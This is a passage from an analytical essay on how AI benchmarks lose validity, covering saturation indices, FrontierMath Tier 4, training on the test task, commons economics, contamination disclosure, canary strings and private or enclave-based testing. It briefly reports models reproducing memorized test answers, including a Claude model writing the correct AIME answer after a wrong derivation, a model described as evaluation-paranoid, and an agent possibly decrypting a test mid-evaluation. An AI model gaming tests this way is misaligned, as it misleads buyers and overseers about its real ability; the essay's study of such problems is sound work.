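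Other items are faulty from the start. The answer key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the automatic check may reject good solutions, as OpenAI found in at least 16 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. A random split would leave about as many faults in the sealed half as in the published one. Such faults can go unnoticed for years because they barely lower the scores of weak models. If the checks on 10 percent of a test's items reject every correct answer, a model that would otherwise score 30 percent scores about 27, while a perfect model scores 90.

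Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for treating a score as an estimate of performance on new cases. The items must be independent of the models, they must be independent samples from the same population as the new cases, and there must be enough of them. Contamination and adaptive overfitting violate the first condition. Outdated answers violate the second, because the new cases reflect facts that have changed since the test was written. Saturation violates none of the three. A score of 98 percent on a saturated digit-reading test can be accurate, and the test still works for a buyer who only wants to know whether a model can read digits.

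*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that total scores seldom reveal which of these problems a test has. The effects of some problems can cancel out. Suppose a model would solve 60 percent of sound, unfamiliar problems. It has memorized 12 percent of a test's items, and another 8 percent are faulty and mark every correct answer wrong. Its score is 12 + 0.8 × 60 = 60 percent. That total is correct, although a fifth of the items provide no information about the model's skill.

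Results for individual items contain more clues. If weak models pass an item and strong ones fail it, the answer key is probably wrong, and if older models pass and newer ones fail, the answer may be out of date. The same paper describes OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models that makes such checks possible for more than 160,000 items. But if every model passes an item, it may have become too easy, or every model may have memorized it. These two explanations matter most here, and pass rates alone cannot separate them. Telling them apart takes fresh items of the same kind, like the school mathematics problems that Scale AI's researchers wrote to match GSM8k.

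### Progress and exposure in one formula

Esposito and Zhang's formula for an item's discriminating power, φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*), keeps the two explanations apart. Progress raises *c*, the ability of the best models, relative to the item's difficulty θ, while exposure raises *z*. A test's validity, in their sense of the word, is the weighted sum of these values over all its items. They leave the exact shape of φ open, so any numerical example has to assume one. With φ(*x*) = exp(−*x*²), some typical items come out as follows:

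| Item | θ − *c* | *z* | Discriminating power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier, unseen | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| At the frontier, heavily exposed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| One unit too easy, half exposed | −1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Two units too easy, unseen | −2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Two units too hard, unseen | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |

A heavily exposed item of the right difficulty is worth about ten times as much as a completely secret one that is two units too easy. Keeping easy items secret therefore preserves little value. Complete exposure could lower the value of the item in the fourth row by only 0.02, because model progress has already removed the rest.

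The power of the item in the third row has fallen by 82 percent, from 1.00 to 0.18, because of both progress and exposure. Progress alone would have left it at 0.37 and exposure alone at 0.50, so progress contributed somewhat more to the loss. Someone who saw only the total fall might blame leaked questions for all of it.

The last row shows that an item too hard for every AI system becomes more informative as the systems improve, until the best of them reach its level, and then becomes less informative. Exposure cannot make an item more informative in this model. A test made up of such items gets better for a while, even if nobody changes it.

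The units in this example are arbitrary, and Esposito and Zhang use the model to clarify their reasoning, without estimating θ or *z* for any real test. Their data concern a different part of the argument, that hard items are expensive to replace because few people can write them, and don't show how fast tests wear out. The data come from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation work, and cover more than a thousand professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. Most earned more per hour from this work than from their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This suggests that people who can do difficult expert work are scarce, though micro1 profits from that scarcity and the tasks were not all test writing.

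### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on how often tests stop separating models. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers and from widely cited papers, filtered them, and added some to cover neglected types. The final set had 60 text-only benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including the scores of the top five models.

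Akhtar and colleagues then calculated a saturation index for each benchmark, which compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the gap that chance could produce:

1. For a score *s* on *n* items, take *s*(1 − *s*)/√*n* as the squared standard error, a measure of chance variation.
2. Add the squared standard errors of the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅, and take the square root to get the standard error of the gap.
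3. Divide the gap *s*₁ − *s*₅ by this standard error to get *R*.
4. The index is exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Suppose a test has 500 items, and the best model scores 81 percent and the fifth-best 78 percent. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the standard error of the gap is √((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.78 × 0.22)/22.4), or 12 points. The 3-point gap is a quarter of that, which gives an index of about 0.94. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

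The usual formula for a standard error divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues used √*n* instead because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have seemed almost immune to saturation. With the usual formula, the index in the example drops from 0.94 to 0.25, which counts as low. On a test of 10,000 items, a gap of 3 points between these scores is more than five ordinary standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet the square-root version still gives an index of 0.76, which counts as highly saturated.

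By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Counting every item could only lower the index, so "nearly half" is best read as the result of a generous definition. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but 82 percent of them moved to a different one of the five categories. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

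Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The share that were saturated rose from 42.9 percent of those released within the past two years to 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, and the average saturation index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analyzed all the properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect, because they can detect smaller differences.

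Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers' repeated efforts to do well on a fixed test gradually push scores closer together, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. The sealed half of a test would also become more saturated with age, because models improve every year whether or not anyone has seen the items. Comparing heavily used tests with less-used tests of the same age is therefore more informative. After adjusting for age, the researchers found no significant association between saturation and either citations or appearances in developers' reports. This is mild evidence against erosion from use as the main cause of saturation, though the sample consisted largely of popular tests.

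### Four hidden tests

Akhtar and colleagues also found no significant difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise test authors not to rely on hidden test sets alone as a long-term defense against saturation. This finding is only weak evidence that secrecy doesn't prevent erosion, because just 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. With 29 of the 60 saturated overall, chance alone would leave all four private benchmarks unsaturated about 6 percent of the time. A count of saturated tests could therefore hardly have revealed a benefit from secrecy, however large.

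A bigger sample would not settle the matter either, because the index measures saturation, or how close together the top scores are, and not inflation, or whether those scores exceed actual skill. Secrecy can fully prevent inflation while the best models still converge on 99 percent through real improvement.

Contamination can even make a test look less saturated. Suppose the best model in the earlier example memorizes about three-quarters of the 500 items, which raises its score from 81 to 95 percent, while the fifth-best model stays at 78. The index falls from 0.94 to 0.05, which suggests that the test now separates the top models very well, but most of the gap comes from the best model having seen the questions.

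Saturation can also be a good sign. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when scores converge near the top of a well-made test of a clearly defined skill, it may simply mean that models have mastered that skill.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest mathematics tests ever written for AI, rose from about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, although Epoch AI kept almost all of the test unpublished. Epoch AI had launched FrontierMath in 2024 because the best models' scores on older tests such as GSM8k had become hard to tell apart. Tier 4 added 50 research-level problems, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers drawing on their own research. Epoch AI once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath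 Tier 4* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the 97.6 percent score and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had special access, so the problems were not fully sealed. Epoch AI's 2025 report *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had by then solved 8 problems at least once, including 5 of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. So it solved a quarter of the held-back problems and about a tenth of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. The numbers are small, but there is similar evidence from a rival, Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2 percent without the company having that access.

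The solutions also look like the product of skill. The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote the problem that was solved last. According to henry, Pantone said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Tier 4 had faulty problems too, so the scores from 2025 and 2026 come from different versions. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, and in Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of these are public, and Astra's score of 97.6 percent matches 40 correct answers on the other 41.

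The repairs made high scores possible, since a model cannot get 97.6 percent on a test with that many errors except by luck. But they explain little of the rise in scores. Tier 4 had 31 problems that needed neither correction nor removal, yet all models together had solved only 3 problems when the test came out. By September 2026, Astra was missing just one problem on the private set. Most of the test's power to separate models therefore disappeared because models improved, and this would have happened even if the test had never been used.

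Models can saturate a test without exhausting its subject. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. To solve a problem, a system had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One of the systems, Astra, solved 3 percent of the problems, and the other four solved none.

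The saturation index for those results is about 0.78, so a new test with 66 unsolved problems would rank among the highly saturated ones. Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, *stagnation*, for when the top models are statistically alike but not near the test's ceiling. They concede that stagnation and saturation are often hard to distinguish, and their index does not separate them because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, the problems are still well above the frontier, and the test should become more informative as models improve.

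### Practice for the test task

A learner driver who practices parallel parking for the driving test still learns to park, but one who memorizes the examiner's route hasn't learned to drive anywhere else. AI developers often do something between the two. They add quiz-style questions to training data, rewrite ordinary text as questions and answers, or choose the mixture of training data that gives better benchmark scores, all without needing any items from the test.

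In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined how much such preparation affects comparisons. They scored 56 language models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8k and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They split the models at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such preparation. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8k.

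They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8k. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap between them at a given amount of computation shrank to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. A little extra training therefore gave the older models nearly all of the newer models' apparent advantage.

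To test this explanation, the researchers tried to reproduce the gap. They gave copies of the older models some practice, and these copies scored about 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8k, slightly more than the real gap between older and newer models. When both groups then got the full preparation, the difference disappeared again.

Memorized test items could also have produced the original gap, but another experiment makes that unlikely for MMLU. ARC and HellaSwag are older tests with four possible answers per question. In the usual version, the model is not shown the options, and its answer is whichever one it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models did no better than older ones in this version. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then listed the four options after each question and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU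 does. In this format, the newer models beat the older ones by about as much as on MMLU. The questions and answers were the same in both versions, so the newer models' advantage probably came from being better at multiple choice, not from knowing more of the answers.

Whether practice for the task counts as erosion depends on what people take the score to mean. Suppose half of MMLU had never been published. Newer models would do better on that half too, because it also consists of multiple-choice questions. If people use the score only to draw conclusions about unseen questions of the same kind, it is as valid as ever. For the same reason, Scale AI's new mathematics problems could not have revealed this kind of practice.

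But few people use MMLU to learn how well a model picks from a list of four. They read it as a measure of knowledge, and for that purpose the extra 7 points were misleading. Keeping the items in a drawer doesn't hide what sort of test MMLU is or that a high score on it brings attention, so developers still have a reason to prepare for it. They would have had less reason if the whole test had remained unknown. So when MMLU is used to measure knowledge, at least some of the loss does seem to come from publishing and using the test, even if no item ever leaked.

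The 19 points on GSM8k are harder to dismiss. A model that has practiced 600,000 mathematics problems and can solve new ones has gained a skill that some people want, like the driver who has learned to park. The score would mislead only someone who took it as a sign of better general reasoning.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice" and assume it is acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Esposito and Zhang instead include both leaked items and optimization for a test's format in the exposure term *z*. Including format optimization seems reasonable for MMLU, but for GSM8k it would treat learning mathematics as damage to a mathematics test, and a single exposure term cannot separate the two cases.

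Despite the experiment's result, the newer models' lead can still matter to users. Most people use a model as it comes, so one that already handles a task is better for them than one that could learn to. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) draws this distinction, describing ordinary testing as a measure of how ready a model is for use and testing after equal preparation as a measure of its potential.

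One study compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models before and after the models received equal preparation. Under ordinary testing, the rankings often conflicted, even between benchmarks meant to test similar skills. The average agreement between two rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship), was 0.52. After equal preparation it was 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a random pair of models in the same order about 88 percent of the time, up from 76 percent.

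So the damage that practice does to rankings can largely be reversed without new test items. Contamination can't be repaired this way, because more training on the same items would only make all the models reproduce the answers. But reversing the effect of practice takes a lot of training. It required 1,464 separately trained models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The method also works only for tests that come with suitable practice material, and only when every model in the comparison can be trained, which outsiders can rarely do with the leading commercial models.

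## How wide use adds value to a benchmark, and who bears the loss

A test that only one developer runs cannot show how that developer's models compare with anyone else's. Common use is part of the definition that *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) adopts, in which a benchmark combines data and a metric that a research community has picked up as a "shared framework for the comparison of methods". Benchmarks are anti-rival in this respect, since each new user makes them more valuable to the others. But the scores can become less valid at the same time, so the best amount of use depends on which effect is stronger.

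### What common use adds

The most obvious gain is comparable scores. A score of 71 percent on a developer's private test means little to an outsider, but on a test that 50 other models have taken, it shows how the model compares with them. Reuel and colleagues note that developers use benchmarks to compare models at release, and that governments use them too, for example in the UK AI Safety Institute's testing framework and under the EU's AI Act.

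A common test also gives researchers a common goal. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) severely criticizes current practice but credits public leaderboards with spurring significant breakthroughs. Results on ImageNet support this claim, since the methods that scored best on the original images also did better on new ones.

Wide use also exposes errors. Outside engineers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public, and their audit benefited everyone who used the test, including people who had done none of the work. The same faults might go unnoticed for years in a test that one company keeps private.

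Openness can even help against contamination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing items in a standard format helps developers recognize them and filter them out of training data. Publishing the models' responses as well gives outsiders some evidence for checking a developer's claim to have filtered the items out. Openness should help mainly with exact copies, because current filters handle reworded items badly.

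### Why zero erosion is not the aim

As a rough measure of how much a benchmark tells people, multiply the number of models it compares by the share of its validity that remains. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Models compared | Remaining validity | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 20 |

The first test has kept nearly all its validity but is the least useful of the three. Even the third, which is overused, is more useful. In general, another user is worth having as long as the number of models rises by a larger percentage than validity falls. The invented figures lie close to the curve *v* = *e*^(−*n*/100), where *v* is the remaining validity and *n* the number of models. On that curve, the product of *n* and *v* peaks at 100 models, when only 37 percent of the validity is left.

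The exact peak means little because it depends on what one counts. If value is measured by the pairs of models that people can compare, the three tests offer 10, 1,225 and 19,900 pairs. Multiplying by validity gives 9.5, 735 and 1,990, so the most worn test has the highest value. But few people need to compare the 150th model with the 180th. Both measures also give a nearly worthless score a small positive value, though a buyer who trusts a score with a tenth of its validity left may choose worse than one who has no score. Reuel and colleagues cite guidance on environmental benchmarks in which a misleading benchmark is the worst case.

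Still, the least-used test ranks last on both measures. Economists reason similarly about fisheries. The sustainable catch and the most profitable catch are both above zero, and according to Hess and Ostrom, Gordon and Scott showed that unlimited fishing would exceed either one.

The example also assumes that validity falls with the number of models scored. In the benchmarks that researchers have studied most closely, repeated scoring did little damage, and the clearest losses came from test items in training data. A public test's items can end up there even if the test has only five users. If this is the main way tests lose validity, leaving a test unused does little to preserve it, and people should score as many models as they can before its items get into training data.

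### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

Developers may not choose the amount of use that is best for everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers use the same benchmark. A developer that inflates its score, for instance by training on the items, gains 3 units of profit. But this also makes people trust the benchmark less, which reduces the profit of all ten developers, including the one responsible, by 0.5 units each.

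If only one developer inflates its score, it gains 3 and loses 0.5, so it comes out 2.5 ahead. If all ten do it, each gains 3 and loses 5, ending up 2 worse off than if nobody had. Yet a developer that stops while the other nine carry on loses 4.5 instead of 2. Whatever the others do, a developer is 2.5 better off inflating its score.

The biologist Garrett Hardin made this kind of trap famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). He imagined herders who share a pasture. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) explains that the owner of an extra cow gets all the benefit, while all the herders share the cost. So each herder keeps adding cows, even knowing that together they will ruin the pasture. Hardin saw only two solutions, government control or private ownership, and somebody outside the group had to impose either one.

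Hess and Ostrom object that Hardin described a pasture "open to all" as if every jointly owned pasture were like that. Many later models also assumed that users were all alike, cared only about short-term profit, never talked to each other and could not change the rules. Hess and Ostrom grant that these assumptions are close enough to the truth in some cases, such as the collapse of the California sardine fishery. But Elinor Ostrom documented many shared resources that have lasted. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) says such resources need some policing of the boundary, to limit who can come in, and a way for users to govern themselves. It adds that the historical English commons "were stolen" rather than collapsing.

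In the invented example, a rule against inflating scores would work if the expected penalty were more than 2.5. If the group caught one breach in four, the penalty would have to be more than 10.

The leading developers have some of the advantages that help herders cooperate. They are few, they know each other, and five of them belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But anyone can download a public test, so developers cannot limit who uses it. Monitoring is also harder, because developers cannot see each other's training data the way herders can count each other's cows.

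Someone also has to make and enforce the rules. Hess and Ostrom point out that this work is itself a public good, since everyone in the group benefits whether or not they helped, so each member is tempted to leave it to the others. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with an attempt to organize a common protocol. Each developer would have used the same tools and scripts to measure how much of a shared set of benchmarks appeared in its training data. Writer, Meta and Cohere were among the few that showed interest. The researchers say the protocol wasn't adopted more widely because developers lack incentives to be transparent.

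A less demanding and more widely adopted convention is to put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in a test's files so that developers can drop any document containing it from their training data. But Zhang and colleagues note that copies of a test may lose the string, and that the material the test items were built from usually never had one. The string also protects a test only from developers who choose to look for it.

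### How developers differ from herders

Hardin's herder knows he is adding a cow, but a developer whose crawler picks up a test may not know it has happened, and a promise not to cheat would not change what the crawler collects. Incentives still matter because the developer decides how hard to look for test material. Thorough filtering costs money and can only lower the developer's score, while much of the benefit goes to others. These incentives can therefore lead developers to damage a benchmark through neglect as well as dishonesty, though accidental contamination should be easier to reduce because nobody is trying to hide it.

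Unlike grass, buyers can react. If they knew which scores to distrust, they could remove the reward for inflating them. In the example, they would have to discount more than five-sixths of the gain, reducing it from 3 to less than 0.5. But buyers who cannot tell which developers inflate their scores may discount everyone equally, which makes matters worse. Suppose buyers expect 5 points of inflation and subtract 5 from every score. They will correctly read an inflated 75 as 70, but they will also read an honest developer's 70 as 65, so the honest developer bears the loss.

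Suspicion of reported benchmark scores is already widespread. Zhang and colleagues recall that in 2023 OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on CodeForces problems and said there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. In other cases, nobody outside the company can settle the dispute. For example, critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and OpenAI denied it.

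The losses also fall on different people. Hardin's herders ruin their own pasture, but many of those who lose from an inflated score do not build models, such as hospitals that buy the wrong system and regulators who misjudge what a model can do. This matters for Ostrom's remedy, because developers who govern themselves have reason to count only their own losses. If each developer lost 0.2 instead of 0.5 from every inflated score, all ten could inflate their scores and each would still gain 1 overall. There would be no tragedy among the developers, and they would have no reason to agree on a rule, however much their customers lost. A factory polluting a river would then be a better comparison than a pasture.

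Unlike a fisher, whose restraint leaves fish for others to catch, a developer that keeps test items out of its training data benefits from its own restraint. It keeps a valid measurement of its model, whatever its rivals do, because a test loses its validity separately for each model. But only the developer can be sure the measurement is valid, and a private test could give it the same information. The public sees a lower score, and a less careful rival can outrank the developer with a weaker model that has memorized some of the items. Wohnig and colleagues describe an uneven field in which well-resourced teams can game the tests "while more cautious researchers underreport". When developers compete for rank, carelessness by some harms those who are careful, even if nobody's trust in the benchmark declines.

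### What developers disclose

Buyers could reward careful developers if they knew how much of a test appeared in each model's training data, which researchers call train-test overlap. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues sought this information for 30 developers that had published scores on public benchmarks. Nine met their standard, four by releasing their training data and five by publishing an analysis. Three of the nine had provided new information after the researchers contacted them. The standard was fairly low, because it required a clear description of the method but the researchers did not judge whether the method was good.

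A year later the results were worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their main models. Twelve published capability scores, but none adequately disclosed overlap. Even IBM, which earned 95 of the 100 points, missed that one. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the index leaves out non-profit developers, which had supplied some of the open training data in 2024. However, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer all met the 2024 standard, and none earned the point for their newer models.

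The latest count, from August 2026, is in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026). Two outside readers examined documents that report AI test results. For the first capability score in each, they looked for any mention of keeping the test items out of training data or checking for them there. None of the 12 system cards they read, which are the reports developers publish with new models, mentioned this. Of the 38 documents in the final count, eight mentioned it and two described it fully, both of them papers presenting benchmarks.

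The developers may still have checked. The count excludes anything a document says about its other tests, and a system card may cover dozens. The 12 cards also came from only four organizations. Developers said somewhat more about answers that a model might find during the test. In four of the nine system cards where this was possible, they mentioned some precaution but did not describe it fully.

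New reporting standards do not necessarily fix this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for compiling published test results, records contamination only in free-text notes, which do not count toward its completeness score. A developer could therefore get a perfect score without mentioning contamination.

Developers benefit from withholding overlap figures as long as readers do not hold it against them. If buyers assumed the worst about any score without an overlap figure, developers with little overlap would want to publish theirs, and those that still published nothing would look even more suspicious. This has not happened, which suggests that most buyers do not react that way. Another possible reason is that the figures are hard to produce and compare. Zhang and colleagues found that methods differ between developers, and sometimes between two models from the same developer, so a reader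 could not safely compare one company's 3 percent with another's 6 percent.

Angulo and colleagues propose a form that accepts "unknown" as an answer. This would make it easier for people who test other companies' models to answer honestly, since they cannot see the training data. It would also distinguish questions that nobody can answer from questions that nobody asked. But outsiders could not verify the answers, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that the form can make missing claims easy to notice but cannot prevent false ones.

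### Why valid tests get too little money

Someone also has to pay for a valid test in the first place. The maker pays for experts, checks for errors and contamination, and the computers that run the test, while much of the benefit goes to researchers, regulators, buyers and the public. Esposito and Zhang express this with a single parameter, α, the share of a test's social value that its maker captures. Let *V*(*B*) be the social value of validity *B*, and *C*(*I*) the cost of investing an amount *I* in it. The best level of investment for society is where one more unit adds as much value as it costs:

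*V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*).

The maker counts only its own share of the value, and stops where

α*V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*).

Since α is less than 1, and each further unit of investment adds less value and costs more than the last, the maker stops investing too early. Suppose that after *I* units, the next one adds 100 − *I* to social value and costs *I*. The best level for society is 50 units, where 100 − *I* = *I*. A maker that captures a quarter of the value stops at 20, where 0.25(100 − *I*) = *I*. These numbers are invented. Esposito and Zhang do not estimate α for any real benchmark, so their result shows that makers invest too little but not by how much.

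They call a benchmark non-rival yet treat its validity as something that can run out. If benchmarks were purely non-rival, the only problem would be that people make too few good ones. But if use erodes validity, people may also wear out the good ones too fast, because neither makers nor users bear the full consequences of what they do.

Existing benchmarks have the flaws one would expect from thin investment, though these could have other causes. Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found large differences in quality. Most of the benchmarks did not report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate. Recognition is lacking as well as money, since Wohnig and colleagues report that machine learning researchers give less status to building datasets than to inventing models.

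A maker with a stake in the results may invest more in a benchmark, but not necessarily in its validity. Esposito and Zhang also find that companies have more reason to influence a benchmark's design when more depends on its scores and when it is easier to influence. They think this mostly happens through the choice of items. In an example from Wohnig and colleagues, two models each solve half of all tasks of some kind, but the test includes only tasks that the first model solves and the second does not. The first scores 100 percent and the second zero, although they are equally good. Selection can also bias a test unintentionally. Wohnig and colleagues say that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newer model.

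A developer that captures only part of a benchmark's value may still invest in it. OpenAI paid for the review that produced SWE-bench Verified and then gave the result to its competitors, presumably because its own share of the benefit was worth the cost. Developers would invest more if they pooled their money. In the invented example, a developer that captures 5 percent of the value would invest about 5 units on its own. Ten such developers acting as one would capture half of the value and invest 33. That is still well short of 50, because the other half of the value goes to people outside the group. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend sustained public or quasi-public funding.

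## Keeping the questions private: what it protects and what it costs

If publishing a test puts its questions into training data, the obvious remedy is to keep them secret. Secrecy makes a test excludable, because its owner can decide who takes it. In the Ostroms' scheme, a hidden test is a private good if scoring still makes it less useful, and a club good if not. Thousands of scores did little damage to the tests on Kaggle and ImageNet, so a well-kept hidden test is probably closer to a club good, like a journal subscription. Test owners keep questions secret to different degrees, and each degree stops different leaks.

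### Canary strings

The mildest measure is a canary string, which marks a file so developers can filter it out but leaves the questions public. Every task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, contains one, and the idea spread to many later tests. The string also helps detect whether a test was used in training, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out. If a model can recite the string, the developer probably trained it on something that contained the string.

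Several leading models can reproduce the BIG-bench string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, found that Google's Gemini 3 does so reliably. A follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, reports the same ability in Claude Opus 4.5 and three older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that marked documents were not all filtered out of the training data. It does not prove that the developers trained on BIG-bench itself, because people also include the string in blog posts about testing AI.

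Google does not filter on canary strings. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company uses other methods to remove test material. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied to the post that Google searches for the questions themselves, which also catches copies without the string. The post's objection is that this misses any test Google didn't think to look for. Both points are right, and the person who replied would prefer to combine this search with filtering on the string.

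Anthropic says it filtered Claude Opus 4.5's training data for canary strings and also matched text against tests in two ways. One filter removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, so a forum post about a single question would pass. The other removed documents that shared more than 40 percent of their 20-token sequences with a test. Anthropic still found material in the training data from the AIME, a US mathematics contest for high school students, including reworded questions, official solutions and answers written by models. On one AIME problem, Claude Opus 4.5 made a mistake, arrived at the fraction 27903/32768 and then had to add the numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is the correct answer to the problem.

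### Encrypted files and withheld answers

Test makers can also encrypt the file and publish the password next to it. People can still read the questions, but a web crawler collects only meaningless characters. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists encryption among the remedies researchers have proposed, along with withholding the data and demanding guarantees that developers will not train on it. Unlike a canary string, encryption works even if developers do not filter their training data. It fails once a reader posts a decrypted copy, and an AI agent that can browse the web and run code could decrypt the file during the test.

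Gating, which makes people register before downloading a file, fails in the same way. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that a gated test can reach a model indirectly, for instance through a larger dataset that includes it or text written by a model already exposed to it.

Other authors publish the questions but keep the answers private. This withholds the most damaging part, since leaked answers helped a search agent on the medical test MedMCQA far more than leaked questions did. The protection lasts until someone solves the questions and posts the solutions, which language models can now do in bulk. Only the owner can mark the test, so developers have to submit their answers for scoring, and the scores can reveal the answer key.

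### When the questions travel to the model

If the owner keeps the whole test secret and runs it privately, crawlers can't collect the questions. But the questions still have to reach the model, and leading developers usually keep their models on their own servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, argue that this makes AI tests harder to protect than school exams. A student remembers only part of an exam, whereas testing a commercial model means sending every question in full to a company that could store it.

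The ARC Prize deals with this by having two hidden sets. ARC-AGI-2, its test of abstract puzzles, has a public evaluation set, a semi-private set and a private set, with 120 puzzles in each. The ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set, so those puzzles pass through the companies' servers. The private set is for a Kaggle contest whose entries run without internet access. If a company stored the semi-private puzzles, the private ones would still be safe. But the strongest commercial models cannot be tested on the best-protected puzzles, because their developers do not enter them in the contest.

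A newer approach hides the questions from the developer and the model's parameters from the tester. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a trial of this approach that Google announced in August 2026. Both sides load their material into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory while it works and can prove which program it is running. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used unreleased prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used an open-source model and a public dataset, so neither side had anything to keep secret.

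Google says that contracts and rules against logging had already kept outside testers' prompts confidential. With the enclave, testers no longer have to take its word for this. But the trial used one of Google's smaller models and ran on Google's cloud service, so the testers still depended partly on the company they were testing. An enclave also doesn't limit what the scores reveal.

### Questions a model can answer but not learn from

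Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a way to publish a test without making it useful as training data. Let *D* be the questions in plain text and φ a transformation of them. The published version φ(*D*) is "contamination-resistant" for a model *M* if it meets two conditions:

- *M* can still do the task when it receives φ(*D*).
- No training step on φ(*D*) improves the model's general performance.

In practice, recovering *D* from φ(*D*) must be too difficult or too expensive to be worthwhile. The model must also produce about the same output for both versions, *M*(φ(*D*)) ≈ *M*(*D*), and there must be a way to convert φ(*D*) for other models.

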